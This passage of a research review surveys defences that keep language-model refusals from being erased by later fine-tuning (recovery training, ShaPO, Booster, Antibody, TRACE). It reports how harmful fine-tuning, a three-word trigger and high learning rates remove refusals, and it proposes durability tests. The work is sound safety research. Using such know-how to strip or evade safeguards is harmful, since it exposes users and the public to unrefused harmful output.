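| Harmful examples with a trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |

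(The data in the last row teaches the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a three-word trigger, and the test requests contained it.)

The two models learned the harmless tasks about equally well, scoring 99.1% and 99.0% on SQL and 41.7% and 42.0% on mathematics. Learning less therefore doesn't explain why the recovery-trained model kept its refusals. But after training on the harmful examples, that model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

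A harmful reply needs both a compliant opening and a harmful continuation, which may explain the difference. Harmless data changes how replies open but contains no harmful continuations. Suppose it raises the chance of a compliant opening to 25% in both the shallow and the deep model from the earlier invented example. The shallow model, which continues harmfully after 90% of compliant openings, would then give harmful replies to 22.5% of requests, compared with 0.25% for the deep model, which continues harmfully after 1%. Harmful examples train both the opening and the continuation, so depth protects less against them. Researchers could test this explanation by prefilling harmful openings after the later fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues report no such test.

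Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than depth. The recovery-trained model had 10 more epochs of safety training than the original, half of it on ordinary refusals, and there was no control model with the same amount of ordinary training. However, extra refusal training sometimes made refusals easier to remove in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

On Samsum and SQL, the original model with ten warm-up steps kept its refusals about as well as the model given additional safety training (recovery training) without warm-up. On the harmful examples, the restrained loss with warm-up gave an ASR of about 5% for both models, so recovery training added no further protection there.

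### Sharpness-aware safety training

A different optimizer might also make refusal last. If small changes to the weights barely raise the safety loss, later fine-tuning may have to move the weights further before the model stops refusing. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShaPO, which looks for such weights during preference training. Guo and colleagues used a similar sharpness-aware method, but in later fine-tuning instead of safety training.

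ShaPO first selects the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It trains a linear probe to distinguish safe from unsafe replies by the model's final hidden states, then picks the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose output directions best match the probe's. Every fifth training step then has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the safety loss for the selected weights, and temporarily move those weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss: ε = ρg/‖g‖.
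2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this worse point, then apply the update to the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε), where η is the learning rate.

The other four steps in every five are ordinary ones.

The researchers trained four base models, with 2.8 to 8 billion weights, on pairs of safer and less safe replies. On four safety benchmarks that Llama-3-8B hadn't trained on, adding ShaPO to ordinary DPO reduced its average attack success rate from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge model, and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to another. Applying the same procedure to random neurons made almost no difference.

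Their headline results are far better, at 1.4% for ShaPO against 22.9% for DPO, averaged over both judges. This version of ShaPO appears to build on Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels, which reached 2.1% by itself. So most of the improvement came from the loss function, and the sharpness-aware steps added only 0.7 percentage points.

These experiments measure generalization, not durability. Yang and colleagues tested new kinds of requests and training data with flipped preference labels, but they didn't fine-tune the finished models on anything else. They also used a single learning rate for safety training, 5 × 10⁻⁷. The link to durability is a formula for how far the weights can move before the safety loss L passes a threshold τ:

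distance ≲ √( 2(τ − L) / λ )

Here λ, the largest curvature in the selected weights, was 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. With the same loss and threshold, the lower value extends the distance by 23%. In Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples, most of the original model's refusals disappeared within four steps, so the longer distance might add about one more step.

Guo and colleagues used extra safety training to reduce a related measure of curvature roughly 100-fold, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still removed most refusals.

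### Rehearsing the attack during safety training

Booster (Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, 2025) targets harmful fine-tuning more directly. During safety training, it simulates one step of training on harmful answers and penalizes the model if that step would work well. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) extend the same idea in *Antibody* and compare their method with Booster.

Let L_harm be the loss on a set of harmful answers, and g its gradient. Booster adds this penalty to the ordinary safety loss:

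λ [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − ρg/‖g‖) ]

The bracketed term is how much one simulated step of length ρ would reduce the loss on harmful answers. For a short step, this is roughly ρ‖g‖, so the penalty shrinks the gradients of harmful examples. Meanwhile, the ordinary safety loss keeps harmful answers unlikely.

These two aims conflict, because unlikely tokens produce large gradients at the logits. Booster therefore has to make the logits for harmful answers less sensitive to changes in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that after safety training with their own version of the penalty, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones. After ordinary safety training, the gradients for harmful examples remained relatively large.

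Antibody adjusts the strength of the penalty at each step and also trains the model to refuse after the simulated attack. It then changes the later fine-tuning itself. For each example, it computes

r = log[ π(answer | request) / π(refusal | request) ]

and gives the example a weight proportional to eʳ within its batch. If the model finds a refusal much more likely than the supplied answer, the example hardly affects the update. Like the restrained loss and weight averaging, this works only if the model's developer runs the later fine-tuning. It can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download and train.

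In the main test, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 4,972 examples. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school mathematics problems and 20% harmful questions with answers. A moderation model judged the replies to 699 harmful requests:

| Safety training and later fine-tuning | Harmful replies | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 10.9% |
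| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody, first penalty only | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Antibody, with weighted examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Antibody, complete | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Both defences preserved refusal while still letting the model learn the task. Changing only the safety training cut harmful replies by roughly half, and weighting the examples in later fine-tuning removed most of the rest.

The amount of safety training mattered too. Cutting the number of safety examples from 4,972 to 1,000 raised the rate of harmful replies from 9.1% to 43.5% for Booster and from 1.2% to 8.4% for Antibody. At a fixed number of epochs, fewer examples also mean fewer training steps, so this comparison doesn't show whether the number of examples or the number of steps made the difference.

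### A defence can hold at one setting and fail at another

Booster's result depends heavily on how much later fine-tuning follows. Nguyen and colleagues kept the share of harmful examples at 20% and varied the total number:

| Examples in later fine-tuning | Approximate steps | Harmful replies with Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 625 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 9.1% |
| 1,500 | 1,875 | 31.8% |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 39.5% |
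| 2,500 | 3,125 | 44.5% |

Booster would look nearly perfect in a test with 500 examples, but with 2,500 the model gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests. More epochs and higher learning rates also weakened Booster considerably.

Antibody held up better. Its rate of harmful replies stayed below 10% from 10 to 100 epochs on the mathematics data, and rose sharply only when the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴. But that is a moderate rate for LoRA. Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 throughout, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned at the same rank with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The main Antibody experiments were a gentler test, because their learning rate was 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the rate Guo and colleagues used, and their α was 4 instead of 64, which makes early updates smaller still.

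On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, 24.2% of replies were harmful with Antibody, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training. This weaker result could be due to the 100 epochs of training, or to open-ended instructions being harder to separate from harmful requests than mathematics problems.

Defences against relearning dangerous knowledge depend on learning rate in the same way. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested several of these defences at five learning rates. Some that largely held at the lowest rate failed at a rate five times as high. Relearning knowledge isn't the same as losing refusal, but refusal can disappear within a few steps, so there is little reason to expect it to be less sensitive to learning rate.

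### Why slowing an attacker has limits

Rosati and colleagues also offer a theory of what such defences can achieve. They treat them as attempts to control how quickly training converges. Booster fits this description well, since it penalizes the progress made by a single step. For the best possible method that uses only gradients, on a smooth loss with a single basin, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to

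distance × √(2L / ε)

where L is the largest curvature of the loss, ε is how close to the minimum the training has to get, and the distance is how far the weights must travel. High curvature slows training because it forces the optimizer to use a low learning rate. If L is 100 times as large, training takes about 10 times as many steps.

A defender would struggle to increase the distance because a pre-trained model's weights are usually already close to values that suit a new task. Trapping training in a poor local minimum is also difficult because such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. Rosati and colleagues therefore raise the curvature by changing the weights in a way that leaves the model's outputs the same.

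This is compatible with ShaPO, which lowers curvature, because the two methods act on different losses. ShaPO flattens the safety loss so that a given movement of the weights does less damage to refusal. Rosati and colleagues sharpen the loss that the attacker is trying to reduce, to slow the attacker's fine-tuning.

The paper proves that its method slows ordinary training, but also that someone with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including this one, with resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. It concludes that protection against determined attackers will need methods that do more than control the speed of training.

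Slowing the loss of refusals can still help when the loss is accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service data isn't trying to remove its refusals, and may stop training before the loss becomes serious. For models with open weights, though, anyone who claims that refusals are durable should state how much training they survive rather than suggest that they are permanent.

### Repairing the model afterwards

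A company that runs a fine-tuning service can instead let refusal fail and restore it before releasing the model to the customer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prepare one repair patch for each base model and add it to every fine-tuned version. To train the patch, TRACE alternates between two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, update the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, as a customer's fine-tuning might.
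2. Freeze the model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch to restore refusals while preserving good answers to harmless requests.

The model drifts further from its original state as this continues, so the patch learns to repair both light and heavy damage. The patch is a LoRA adapter of rank 64, even though the simulated customer training changes all the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five epochs on three harmful datasets of different sizes. The table gives the share of safe replies to a separate set of harmful requests. "Single refusal" is the repair from *Safety at One Shot*, which brought the ASR to zero in that paper's test on 100 harmful examples.

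| Repair | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| Single refusal | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on a single refusal restored refusal after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but it did almost nothing after fine-tuning on 1,000. The datasets also differ in content, so the number of examples may not be the only reason. Refusal is easy to restore after light damage, but it may not be after heavier damage.

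TRACE also remained effective after longer fine-tuning. Across runs of 5 to 30 epochs, the share of safe replies never fell below 98.7%, and accuracy on harmless tasks stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the unrepaired models'. The patch needed to be trained on a range of damaged models. When it was trained only on the original model, 16.0% of replies were safe, and when it was trained only on the most damaged model, 9.0% were.

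Li and colleagues assume that customers can choose the learning rate but, as they acknowledge, didn't vary it. The customer fine-tuning in their experiments always changed all the weights, so LoRA is untested. They trained the patch with the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful request, which may teach the model little beyond how to open a reply. They report no test with prefilled answers, and they leave excessive refusal of borderline requests to future work.

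TRACE also restores refusal rather than making it durable. These experiments give no evidence that the restored refusals would last if a customer downloaded the repaired model and trained it again.

### What a durability test must vary

None of these evaluations varied the learning rate, the length of training and the fine-tuning method together:

| Defence | Learning rates in later fine-tuning | Length | Method |
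|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | One per dataset | Full |
| ShaPO | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Booster and Antibody | Several | 10 to 100 epochs | LoRA, rank 32 |
| TRACE | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 to 30 epochs | Full |

Refusal should be called durable only if it survives fine-tuning at three or more learning rates for each method. For full fine-tuning of a model with seven or eight billion weights, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ would cover most of the range in the experiments on harmless data. The rates for LoRA should be about ten times as high. Testing LoRA alone would make a defence look stronger than it is, because LoRA often removes refusal more slowly than full fine-tuning does.

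Researchers should measure refusal after the first few steps and keep measuring until well after the model has learned the new task. Much of the damage from harmless data happens in the first ten steps, but a short run would have missed Booster's failure. Researchers should also train an undefended copy of the model in the same way and compare the two at equal held-out loss.

The data should include harmless, mixed and purely harmful sets, since recovery training did well on harmless data and poorly on purely harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier studies used overlapping examples for safety training, simulated attacks and evaluation, which can make a defence look better than it is. They built separate sets for each purpose.

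The main figure reported should be the worst result across the settings a user can choose, not the average. A fine-tuning service can cap the learning rate and the number of epochs, and then needs to test only the settings it allows. A developer who releases the weights can't set such limits, so the most useful figure is the smallest amount of training, at any tested setting, that raises the ASR above a stated level.
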